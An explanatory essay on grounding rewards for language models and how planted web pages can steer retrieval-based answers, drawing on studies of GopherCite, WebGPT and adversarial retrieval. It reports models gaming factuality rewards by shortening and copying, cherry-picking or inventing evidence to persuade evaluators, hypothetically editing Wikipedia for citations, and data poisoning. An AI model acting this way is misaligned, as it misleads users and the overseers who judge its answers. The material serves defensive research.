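# Grounding rewards and manipulated web content

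## How models answer from web pages, and how they are rewarded for it

A grounding reward is a training signal that scores a language model higher when the pages it works from support its answer. Developers use these rewards because language models make up facts, and a model that keeps to its pages makes up fewer. But anyone can publish a page. Someone who wants an AI system to recommend a product or repeat a rumour can write a page for the system to find, and a model trained this way may be easier to manipulate than one that sometimes contradicts its pages. Whether it is depends on how these systems read the web and exactly what the training rewards.

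### From a question to a cited answer

On its own, a language model answers from memory, using the facts stored in its weights during training (also called parametric knowledge). That memory ends at some date and has gaps before it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for documents relevant to the question and gives their text to the model before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the system does one search and then writes one answer.

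The documentation of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, which lets Claude models search the web, shows how a model answers a question about the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. The model decides to search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". A search engine then ranks the pages in its index. Two classic methods give a rough idea of this ranking. BM25 scores a page by how well its words match the query, and PageRank scores it by the links that point to it. The search returns the top results with their addresses, titles and text, and the text is added to the model's input along with the question. The example has only one result, Wikipedia's article on Shannon. From this input, the model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the page with its address, title and a short extract.

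The extract can be up to 150 characters long. In the example, one link is cited for both Shannon's dates and his birthplace, but the extract gives the dates and ends before giving his birthplace, so a reader who doubts the town has to open the article.

In newer versions of the tool, the model writes a small program to filter the results, and only what passes the filter enters the model's input. A page can therefore rank well and never reach the model.

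Claude also decides whether to search. Anthropic says it searches for recent news, current prices and other things that change, and answers from memory on established facts and mathematics. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things can take ten or more. A system like this goes beyond plain RAG and is called a search agent, meaning a model that chooses its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop and answer.

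In *WebGPT*, an early search agent, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could send a query to Bing, follow a link, search within a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. The model then wrote its answer using only the question and the quotes. An agent gives someone trying to plant a claim more openings than a single search does, because each new query is another chance for the planted page to turn up, though it may also lead the agent to a page that contradicts the claim.

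### When a page contradicts the model's memory

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) contrasts two cases in which a text contradicts a model's memory. In the first, the model's training data ends before Spain beat Argentina in the final of the 2026 football World Cup, so its memory has Argentina as champions. If it is given a page about the final, it should rely on the page. In the second, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, and the model should rely on its memory. Nothing in the text itself shows which source the model should rely on.

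The page-following rate, or f, is the probability that a model gives the page's answer when page and memory disagree. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured something close to f in five models, using 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one confident but false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, under three conditions. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

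| Model | False sentence, then the question | Same, after the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn | Same, with an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Ignorance explains part of the first column, but not most of it. Without a misleading sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. But GPT-5.5 adopted the false claim on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, even when the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer. When a model had given its answer in a real earlier turn, it was less likely to abandon well-known facts than obscure ones. Claude gave up its answer on 95% of the questions about the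 most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most popular.

The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document, but three of them almost never gave it when told to use their own knowledge.

Fouilhé and colleagues found the same instability in 31 open models, most of them small. Larger models relied more on memory, but the wording of the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the Qwen3 family rely on memory about 13 points less, and the Instruct versions of the Ministral-3 family about 21 points more. In every model, the false answer became more likely when the bare false statement was replaced with a fluent passage of roughly 120 tokens (somewhat under a hundred words) that elaborated on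 it. Any figure for f therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and kind of page, rather than the model alone.

The 99% figure comes from prompts with a lone sentence at the top, so it is not the chance that a stranger's web page fools a current assistant. Such a sentence looks much like something the user wants the model to accept, and no other pages compete with it. Jeripity Venkata warns that results from artificial conflicts do not transfer reliably to real retrieval, and *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper about attacks on retrieval systems, notes that stronger models may compare retrieved claims with their memory more often.

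A high f is not a defect in itself. The same paper calls the behaviour useful in ordinary conditions because it lets fresh information replace stale memory. The tendency is usually called *context-faithfulness*, and many developers want more of it. *Task Matters* (2025) gives evidence that which source a model should follow depends on the task, and that blindly following the text or trusting memory alone can do harm.

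### What a reward does to a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and training changes those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the way the company's reasoning models learn to think before they answer.

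The process is quite mechanical. In one widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and an answer's reward $r_i$ counts only in comparison with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the best answer has an advantage $A$ of about +1.4, the worst has about −1.4, and the middle two have zero. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, without pushing the middle two either way. Many set-ups also penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point, to protect its other abilities.

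Preference training makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that a person or a program picked as the better of two. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons from people and used most of them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A later method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the answering model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

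These methods train the model only on a score, without access to what the developer meant, so the result depends heavily on what the score measures. The simplest choice for a search agent is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that agents trained this way did well on their tasks, but their reasoning was not always faithful to what they had retrieved. To address this, the paper adds faithfulness checks to the reward.

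### Paying for support

The generic grounding reward splits an answer into claims and has a checker, usually another language model, test each claim against the pages. It then pays the share that pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write it with sentences as the unit:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(y_s, P) \ge \kappa\right]$$

Here $y_s$ is one of the answer's $n$ sentences and $P$ is the set of retrieved passages. The checker outputs $g$, its estimated probability that the passages support the sentence, and the sentence counts as supported when $g$ reaches the threshold $\kappa$. Developers can use $R$ in reinforcement learning or to rank pairs for preference training.

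For example, an answer about Shannon's birth might contain two claims, the date and the town. If the article supports both, the reward is 1. If the model adds that Shannon liked to juggle, which is true, but the retrieved text doesn't mention it, the third claim fails and the reward drops to two thirds. If someone had changed the year in the article to 1917, the two-claim answer would earn the full reward with 1917 but only half with the correct year, 1916. The checker compares claims only with the page, so a claim counts as "supported" if it follows from the page, even if the page is wrong.

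In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They describe this reward as a proxy for factual correctness. The documents were up to ten web pages per question, returned by a Google search. Only the checker gets them, and the model being trained answers from memory. The rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, a large gain that is a good part of the reason such rewards are popular.

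Models also find ways to raise their reward without doing the intended task. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), at Meta, found that when automatic factuality scores served directly as the reward, models gamed them, for instance by producing less. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the plain share-supported reward, and its score rose from 87 to 99 out of 100 while its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and the portion copied word for word from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. Copying makes it easy for an answer to count as supported, but the answer is then only as reliable as the page.

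Developers have practical reasons to accept all this. Grounding curbs invention, replaces stale facts, and makes answers easier to check, both for the people who train the model and for its users. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether a set of sources supports a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true, and that judges agree with each other more often. They also noted that such training gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick sources that the judges will find convincing. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly against the retrieved text, so that an auditor can verify every claim by reading only the documents. That suits a company whose documents are the authoritative record, but nobody has vouched for the pages a model retrieves from the open web.

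### The attacker

The attacker considered here can only publish web pages or edit pages that accept edits. They have no access to the model's weights or training, and they cannot change the search engine or the user's prompt. Ordinary web publishers have this much access, from a shop owner with a blog to a marketing firm with a few hundred domains.

A manipulated page can contain false evidence or hidden instructions that the model may obey. OpenAI tests for hidden instructions separately, as a security problem called indirect prompt injection. Grounding rewards bear most directly on false evidence, because a checker that compares claims with the page will pass a false claim if the page supports it.

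Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. This rate depends heavily on where the experiment begins. To change an answer on the open web, a page has to rank for a query the attacker can only guess, and its text has to pass any filtering. The model then has to answer from that page rather than from its own memory or the other pages. An experiment that places the page directly in the model's input tests only this last step. With the Shannon question, the attacker can put 1917 on fifty websites in an afternoon, but can't directly control whether the search engine returns any of them, or which year the model gives when its input also includes Wikipedia's 1916.

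## Supported by a page and true are different things

Claude Shannon was born in 1916. If a web page gives the year as 1917, an answer of 1917 is supported by the page but false. A check for support compares the answer with the page's text rather than with the facts. When the pages are right, supported answers are also true, which makes it easy to measure support and report it as truth.

### Two definitions

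*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021), defines an exact test of support. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph that says George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because the hearer can calculate his age from the two dates. The statement "He was 25" can't be tested until someone specifies who "he" is and what time it refers to.

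The person reading the answer still has to use judgement. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that labelling an answer as either grounded or not hides several kinds of support. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat", a model can say what the cat sat on by quoting, but to say that an animal sat there it also needs the premise that a cat is an animal. Whether a quarterly report shows that a company is doing well depends on what counts as doing well, which the report may not settle.

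The definition of truth used here comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions. A claim is true if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though it is consistent with astrology. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the benchmark also scores whether answers are informative.

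A sentence can be supported by a page, true, both or neither, and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) labels sentences with all four combinations. A question from *GopherCite*, a DeepMind blog post (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), can illustrate them: how many times has Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics? It has hosted them twice, in 1932 and 1980, but DeepMind's language model Gopher, answering from memory, added 1936. Suppose someone had also added 1936 to the page.

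| What the page lists | Answer | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 and 1980 | Twice | Yes | Yes |
| 1932, 1936 and 1980 | Three times | Yes | No |
| 1932, 1936 and 1980 | Twice | No | Yes |
| 1932 and 1980 | Three times | No | No |

The edit reverses both entries in the "Supported" column but leaves the "True" column unchanged. Anyone who can edit or publish a page, including an attacker, can do the same.

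A false answer can also come from an accurate page. Ma and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the novel *1984* was written. Its document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the model answers that George Orwell wrote the book in 1949, when the right year is 1948. This answer fails the "according to" test, but a hurried checker could easily accept it. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found the same error in search agents, which answered the user's question with the answer to a related question, taken from a factual page. A prompt telling the agent to check the details of the question made this less common but didn't stop it.

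Most answers contain several claims, which makes support and correctness even harder to judge. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that an answer can be fully grounded but leave out half of what the user asked for, or match the reference answer but add unsupported claims.

Researchers who want to measure support alone have to use false texts, because when a text is true, a correct answer could come from either the text or the model's memory. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) therefore used texts that always imply something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so the grounded answer is always wrong. A model that answers "Rome" shows that it has used the text.

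### GopherCite: well-supported answers that were false

DeepMind encountered the difference between supported and true answers early, with GopherCite, a system that answered questions with a short claim and a word-for-word quote from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it from the 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher. The system sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged and wrote candidate answers from the top results. A reward model then picked the best one. The software could force each quote to match its page exactly, but it passed pages to the model regardless of their source.

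Paid raters provided the training signal. They judged an answer *plausible* if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and *supported* if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and about 33,000 of these comparisons were used to train the reward model. Raters saw the page's title but not its address. They were told to use no outside sources and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. They did have to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so they could catch a false claim from a page only if they already knew it was false.

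The system did well on ordinary questions. Raters found its answers both supported and plausible for 80% of sampled questions typed into Google and 67% of sampled requests for explanations on Reddit. When it declined the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose above 90% and 80%, respectively.

TruthfulQA was much harder. It consists of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. People also publish their misconceptions, so a search can turn up a page that supports the wrong answer. With the quotes in view, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible. When they judged the same answers without the quotes, against the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported, at least 36.9% of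 the answers were supported and plausible but false.

Gopher without the citation training, given only a prompt with sample questions and answers, was truthful 31.0% of the time. GopherCite scored lower mostly because it gave informative answers more often, 96.9% of the time compared with Gopher's 82.2%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative barely changed, from 21.2% for Gopher to 22.2% for GopherCite. The share that were informative but false rose from 61.0% to 74.7%, and GopherCite's false answers came with quotes attached.

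The version in this test was not trained with reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues had fine-tuned it on answers that raters marked as plausible and supported, and the reward model was then used to select the best of 16 candidates. The result is about selecting for support in general, and does not show what reinforcement learning would have added.

In the best-known failure, GopherCite was asked "what does drinking red bull give you?" and answered "wings", quoting "Red Bull's slogan is 'it gives you wings'" from a page about the company. Raters marked this answer plausible and supported. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them", with a quote about the plot of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

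Neither page is wrong. Both answers should probably fail Rashkin and colleagues' test, because according to the page Red Bull has a slogan about wings, which is a different claim from Red Bull giving people wings. Some of GopherCite's gap therefore comes from generous rating. The raters' comments suggest they could see the claims weren't true, and Menick and colleagues thought clearer attention to such cases could narrow the gap.

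"Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes" also describes a deeper problem with the format, which is that a true answer needs a page to quote. If no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow, the model has no evidence for the true answer but can quote the slogan to support the false one. GopherCite correctly answered a question about how much of the brain people use because people have written articles debunking the myth that it's only 10%. A newly invented rumour about a small company is more like the Red Bull case, since the page that started it may be the only page on the subject.

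Some true claims have no short quote that supports them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would take a list of every president's occupations.

Menick and colleagues rejected the obvious fix of letting the model quote only approved sites, because even good sources like Wikipedia contain errors and bias, and no list could cover every claim people ask about. Deciding how far to trust a source is also a hard problem, and they suggested giving human judges AI help with it. In their blog post, they proposed that a future model could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or the truth within a Red Bull advertisement. That would help with slogans and novels, but not with a page that is simply false.

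### WebGPT: raters who also judged the source

OpenAI's WebGPT, the browsing agent that collected quotes before writing an answer, did better on the same benchmark. Nakano and colleagues reported that 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. They credited this to the fact that Bing had already filtered the search results and that they had instructed people to prefer reliable sources.

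Those instructions defined "supported" differently than DeepMind did. Before comparing two answers, raters were to judge how trustworthy each answer's references were and then mark how well those references supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or had a *reliable* reference. Raters didn't have to research the facts themselves. Training used only one of these judgements, the final choice between the two answers. But WebGPT also learned by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations of people using its browser, and the instructions for these asked for trustworthy references too.

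WebGPT only partly learned to judge sources. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it correctly answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it said that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. This is a clearer example of a false answer with a supporting source than the Red Bull answer, because the source itself was unreliable. In its announcement, OpenAI called the reliability of sources a difficult judgement call and doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance.

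The results for both systems and their base models are below. The GPT-3 figures are human ratings from the original benchmark paper, where the "helpful" prompt encouraged the model to be truthful.

| System | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, question-answering prompt | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3, question-answering prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
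| WebGPT | 75% | 54% |

The last column is safer to compare. With the "helpful" prompt, GPT-3 scored well on truthfulness largely because it answered "I have no comment" to about half the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and gave more than twice as many true and informative answers as GPT-3 did with either prompt. GopherCite made almost no progress on this measure.

Judging sources may well have made the difference, but too much else differed between the systems to be sure. WebGPT could search repeatedly and choose from 64 attempts, while GopherCite had one search, one quote and 16 attempts. WebGPT wrote longer answers, which the researchers cut to 50 tokens for this test, and a full sentence has room to explain that something is only a slogan. The raters and their instructions differed too. GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had built more than half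 of the benchmark by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. A fair test would train one system twice, with and without ratings of the sources, and neither team did this.

### References chosen to convince

Even a careful rater sees only the references that the model selected. A model could read ten pages, find nine that contradict its answer and quote only the tenth. Each claim would pass the support test, and the rater would never learn about the other nine. Menick and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model cites a convincing study and the reader doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

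Nakano and colleagues had noted that their own training rewarded this kind of cherry-picking, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. They already saw early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. To test this, they wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming questions on each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. An affirming question might be how old Mozart was when he composed "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", although he didn't compose it. The affirming versions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, but the evidence is weak because there were only 60 questions.

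*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found cherry-picking in a different setting, where models argued for their answers to questions about a passage and human evaluators judged them. The models sometimes defended a wrong answer with selected fragments of the passage, which made judging difficult even for evaluators who checked the argument against the passage. The models also made up evidence both before and after training on human feedback, but the evidence they made up after training was more convincing.

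The OpenAI and DeepMind teams both suggested remedying this with debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim so that the judge sees more than one selection of it.

A model could also create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues wrote that if WebGPT could fill in web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. No human demonstrator had done this, but if the model discovered it by chance, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. An outsider could produce the same result by editing the article, even if the model never learned to do so.

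### When support is the right goal

Sometimes the user wants to know what a document says, whether or not it is right. If someone uploads a contract and asks for a summary, each statement in the summary is short for "According to this contract, ...". That longer statement is true whenever the contract supports it, even if the contract is full of mistakes, and a summary that silently corrected them would be a bad one. If the same person asks an assistant when Shannon was born, the answer has no such prefix, because they want the actual year and the page is only a way to find it.

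*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests the first kind of task. The model has to answer questions about a document in the prompt, summarize it or rewrite it. A response fails if the prompt doesn't support every claim that needs grounding, and another check disqualifies grounded responses that don't do what the user asked. This is a sensible test for such tasks, but a passing response is labeled "accurate" and the overall result is called a "factuality score", so a reader who sees only the score could mistake it for a measure of truth. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes this test in a broader set of factuality benchmarks.

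Support is also the right goal for a company that has already vetted its sources. For example, the healthcare company in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) wants its chatbot to keep to articles the company considers authoritative. But the paper also allows the knowledge base to be "the entire Web", which nobody has vetted.

Researchers' prompts for automatic checkers show whether they are measuring support from a page or truth. Pham and colleagues tell their checker to ignore outside knowledge and reject any detail missing from the document, even a plausible one. They also tell the answering model to use only the passages, so the reward matches the task. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by contrast, Chen and colleagues want a model that is right about the world, and their prompt tells the checker to read the search results "to understand the factual baseline".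 If the results are wrong, the checker will mark true statements that contradict them as errors.

How much this matters depends on how often assistants rely on poor pages. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored four assistants on whether sources supported their claims, and again on whether credible sources did. The two scores differed for all four. Qwen Chat generally avoided non-credible sources, but in the responses that cited at least one, about 60% of the factual content relied on such sources.

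## The argument that grounding rewards make models easier to manipulate

A model that earns its reward by keeping to the page should side with the page more often when its memory disagrees. Usually this helps, because the page is usually right. The worry is about questions for which someone has written the page in order to change the answer. The argument has four premises:

1. Training with a grounding reward raises the page-following rate, f.
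2. Someone with an interest in a question can get a page retrieved for it.
3. The reward does not teach the model to tell honest pages from manipulated ones.
4. Nothing later in the system cancels the rise in f.

If all four hold, attacks succeed more often after the training than before it. A high attack success rate in a current model is only weak evidence of this increase, because the same model might have been just as easy to fool without the reward.

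### What would refute each premise

To test the first premise, a researcher would measure f in one model before and after the training, using the same prompt and pages. If f didn't rise, the argument would fail. Training can raise f. *Context-DPO* (2024) used preference training to make models significantly more faithful to the supplied text. But that method directly trains models to follow the text, whereas a grounding reward works indirectly, by failing claims that the model adds from memory. The training data also matters. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on questions a model can already answer strengthens its reliance on memory, while fine-tuning on texts that contradict its memory strengthens its reliance on the text.

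There may also be little room for f to rise. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which trains a raw model to follow requests, made models more likely to reject a terse false statement. But both raw and tuned models followed a coherent false passage 88% to 100% of the time. An attacker would write a coherent passage, so that is the kind of page to test.

The second premise would be false if planted pages rarely reached the model's input when users asked the questions those pages target. Documented cases of manipulation are relevant here.

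The third would fail if training raised f for honest pages and left it unchanged for manipulated ones. This is doubtful because, if all the training pages are honest, a model that follows every page earns the same reward as one that follows only honest pages. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) makes a similar point about search agents trained with outcome rewards. Clean question-answering collections never require an agent to tell repetition from evidence, and the agent is rewarded for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. Adding manipulated pages to the training wouldn't help unless the reward also penalized false answers.

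The fourth premise is tested on the whole system. If f rose in the model but attacks on the finished product succeeded no more often, something later in the system must have cancelled the rise, perhaps a system prompt, a method of weighing sources by origin, or further training.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that further training can do this. Models summarized 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. Models reported the contradicting claims less faithfully. For Tulu-3 70B, the gap in faithfulness was 4.2 percentage points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after preference training with DPO. A company that applied such training after a grounding reward might undo part of the rise in f. But the test used summaries,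 where overriding the source is a fault. The gap was also close to zero on subjects where the models had no confident belief, so such training would do little against a rumour about an obscure company.

### A worked example

Suppose that on ordinary questions, the retrieved page is right 97% of the time and the model's memory 70% of the time, independently of each other. The model always gives one of the two answers. There are four cases:

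| Page | Memory | Share of questions | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.97 × 0.70 = 67.9% | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.97 × 0.30 = 29.1% | f |
| Wrong | Right | 0.03 × 0.70 = 2.1% | 1 − f |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.9% | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives the accuracy:

$$0.679 + 0.291f + 0.021(1-f) = 0.70 + 0.27f$$

A realistic value for f before training is 0.60, because *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that when all the retrieved text was false, GPT-4o abandoned correct memories in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. At that value, accuracy is 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 86.2%. If training raises f to 0.95, accuracy rises to 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.95 = 95.7%.

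More generally, if pages are right with probability $p$ and memory with probability $m$, accuracy is $m + f(p - m)$. A higher $f$ therefore improves accuracy whenever pages are more accurate than memory, as they usually are on ordinary questions.

On a targeted question, the attacker has made the page wrong, so $p$ is 0. Assuming the model's memory doesn't hold the same false answer, the attack succeeds exactly when the model follows the page. The success rate is therefore $f$, which rises from 60% to 95%. Correct answers fall from 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% to 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%.

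This barely shows in an average over ordinary questions. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions and attackers have targeted 100 of them. The training cuts wrong answers to the other 99,900 from about 13,800 to about 4,300 and raises successful attacks from 60 to 95. Overall accuracy rises to 95.6%. A test set drawn at random from users' questions would contain so few targeted ones that the developer would see a large improvement and no sign of a problem.

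The average weights every question equally, but an attacker targets only a few. A clinic that wants an assistant to recommend it needs to change the answers to perhaps a dozen questions, and it can choose those on which the model's memory is weakest. The 97% reliability of ordinary pages doesn't help someone who asks one of those questions.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions and found that helpful documents brought their answers much closer to the truth, while adversarial documents often made their accuracy collapse. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did better than the other models when given helpful documents, but were still vulnerable to adversarial ones.

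The example depends heavily on the third premise, because it uses the same f for right and wrong pages. Suppose instead that training raised f to 0.95 for right pages and left it at 0.60 for wrong ones. Ordinary accuracy would be 96.4%, slightly better than before, and attacks would still succeed 60% of the time. So if the model can learn to tell right pages from wrong ones, the developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and resistance to attack.

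### Memory can be wrong, stale or poisoned

Making models distrust pages in general would be a poor defence, because a model that ignored its pages would be no safer if its memory were bad. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about events after their training data ended. Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions correctly. If memory is right 5% of the time in the worked example, raising f lifts ordinary accuracy from 60.2% to 92.4%.

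The argument isn't a recommendation to do that, however. Its claim is that the rise in f does harm on targeted questions, and bad memory makes this harm harder to avoid. When Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 false passages and told it to settle conflicts by giving the answer it believed correct, it adopted the false answer on 42.7% of questions about older events and 92.0% of those about newer ones. Memory gave the model some protection on the older events, but an attacker can choose a subject on which it has no such protection.

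Attackers can also try to poison the memory itself. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a model's training data. About 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

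$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

Earlier work found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. To get that many into the training data at this rate, an attacker would have to target nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

If someone poisoned both the memory and the page with the same claim, the model would repeat it whatever the value of f. But this is a much harder attack than publishing a page. The attacker can't control which comments get through and has to wait for the next model, while a manipulated page can work as soon as a search engine returns it. Later training may also remove much of the effect. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning left less than 15% of it in a model with 709 million parameters.

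### Closer reading might expose the false page

A model trained to check every claim against its sources might become a more careful reader and notice when a page contradicts its memory or the other pages. This is the most hopeful possibility for developers, because the same training would then defend the model against manipulation.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five frontier models detect a conflict between a text and their memory. They took questions that all five models reliably answered correctly on their own, added a text supporting a wrong answer, and asked the models to choose an answer and briefly justify it. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Every model was much more likely to keep its correct answer when it mentioned the conflict, so detecting the conflict probably helps. But Gemini and Qwen models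 sometimes mentioned the conflict and still gave the wrong answer.

Models also struggle when pages contradict each other. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave search agents 100 tasks, such as finding which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The agents could work out each answer from two separate chains of records. *DRNOISE* then added one page that directly stated a wrong answer. The four models that did well without this page switched to the false answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved.

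GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of the true records in all 100 runs with the false page, but it stopped sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers put all the records into its input along with the false page, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. So it could read the evidence well enough, but often didn't collect or use it when a page contained a ready answer.

The test is deliberately hard because the true answer is spread across several records, while the false one is stated in a single sentence. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, the share of solved tasks in which the answer changed to the false one fell from 84% to 36%. On the open web, the truth about a well-covered subject is often as easy to find as the falsehood.

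None of these experiments trained a model with a grounding reward, so they don't rule out that such training improves reading. But the plain share-supported reward gives the model little reason to point out contradictions, since a sentence warning that the page is probably wrong may lower the reward if no other page supports it.

### Models can correct a false page when told to

Perhaps the strongest evidence against the argument is that capable models often reject false pages if the prompt tells them to check. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-correction ability. It tested five existing attacks on DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max, with and without common instructions such as "check the text for false information" and "use real-world knowledge". The instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%. If most deployed systems have such a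 prompt, and it works equally well after grounding training, the fourth premise is doubtful.

Small differences in wording can reverse the effect. In one prompt, Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. On older events, this raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. In another, they warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told models to put their own knowledge first. Across five models, this second prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the first, and it changed accuracy on true passages by less than a percentage point.

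To correct itself, a model also needs relevant knowledge. On recent events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers with the better prompt. Even remembering the correct answer may not be enough for a weaker model. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat the text as possibly misleading and to give the factually correct answer. The model had answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% when given a false passage.

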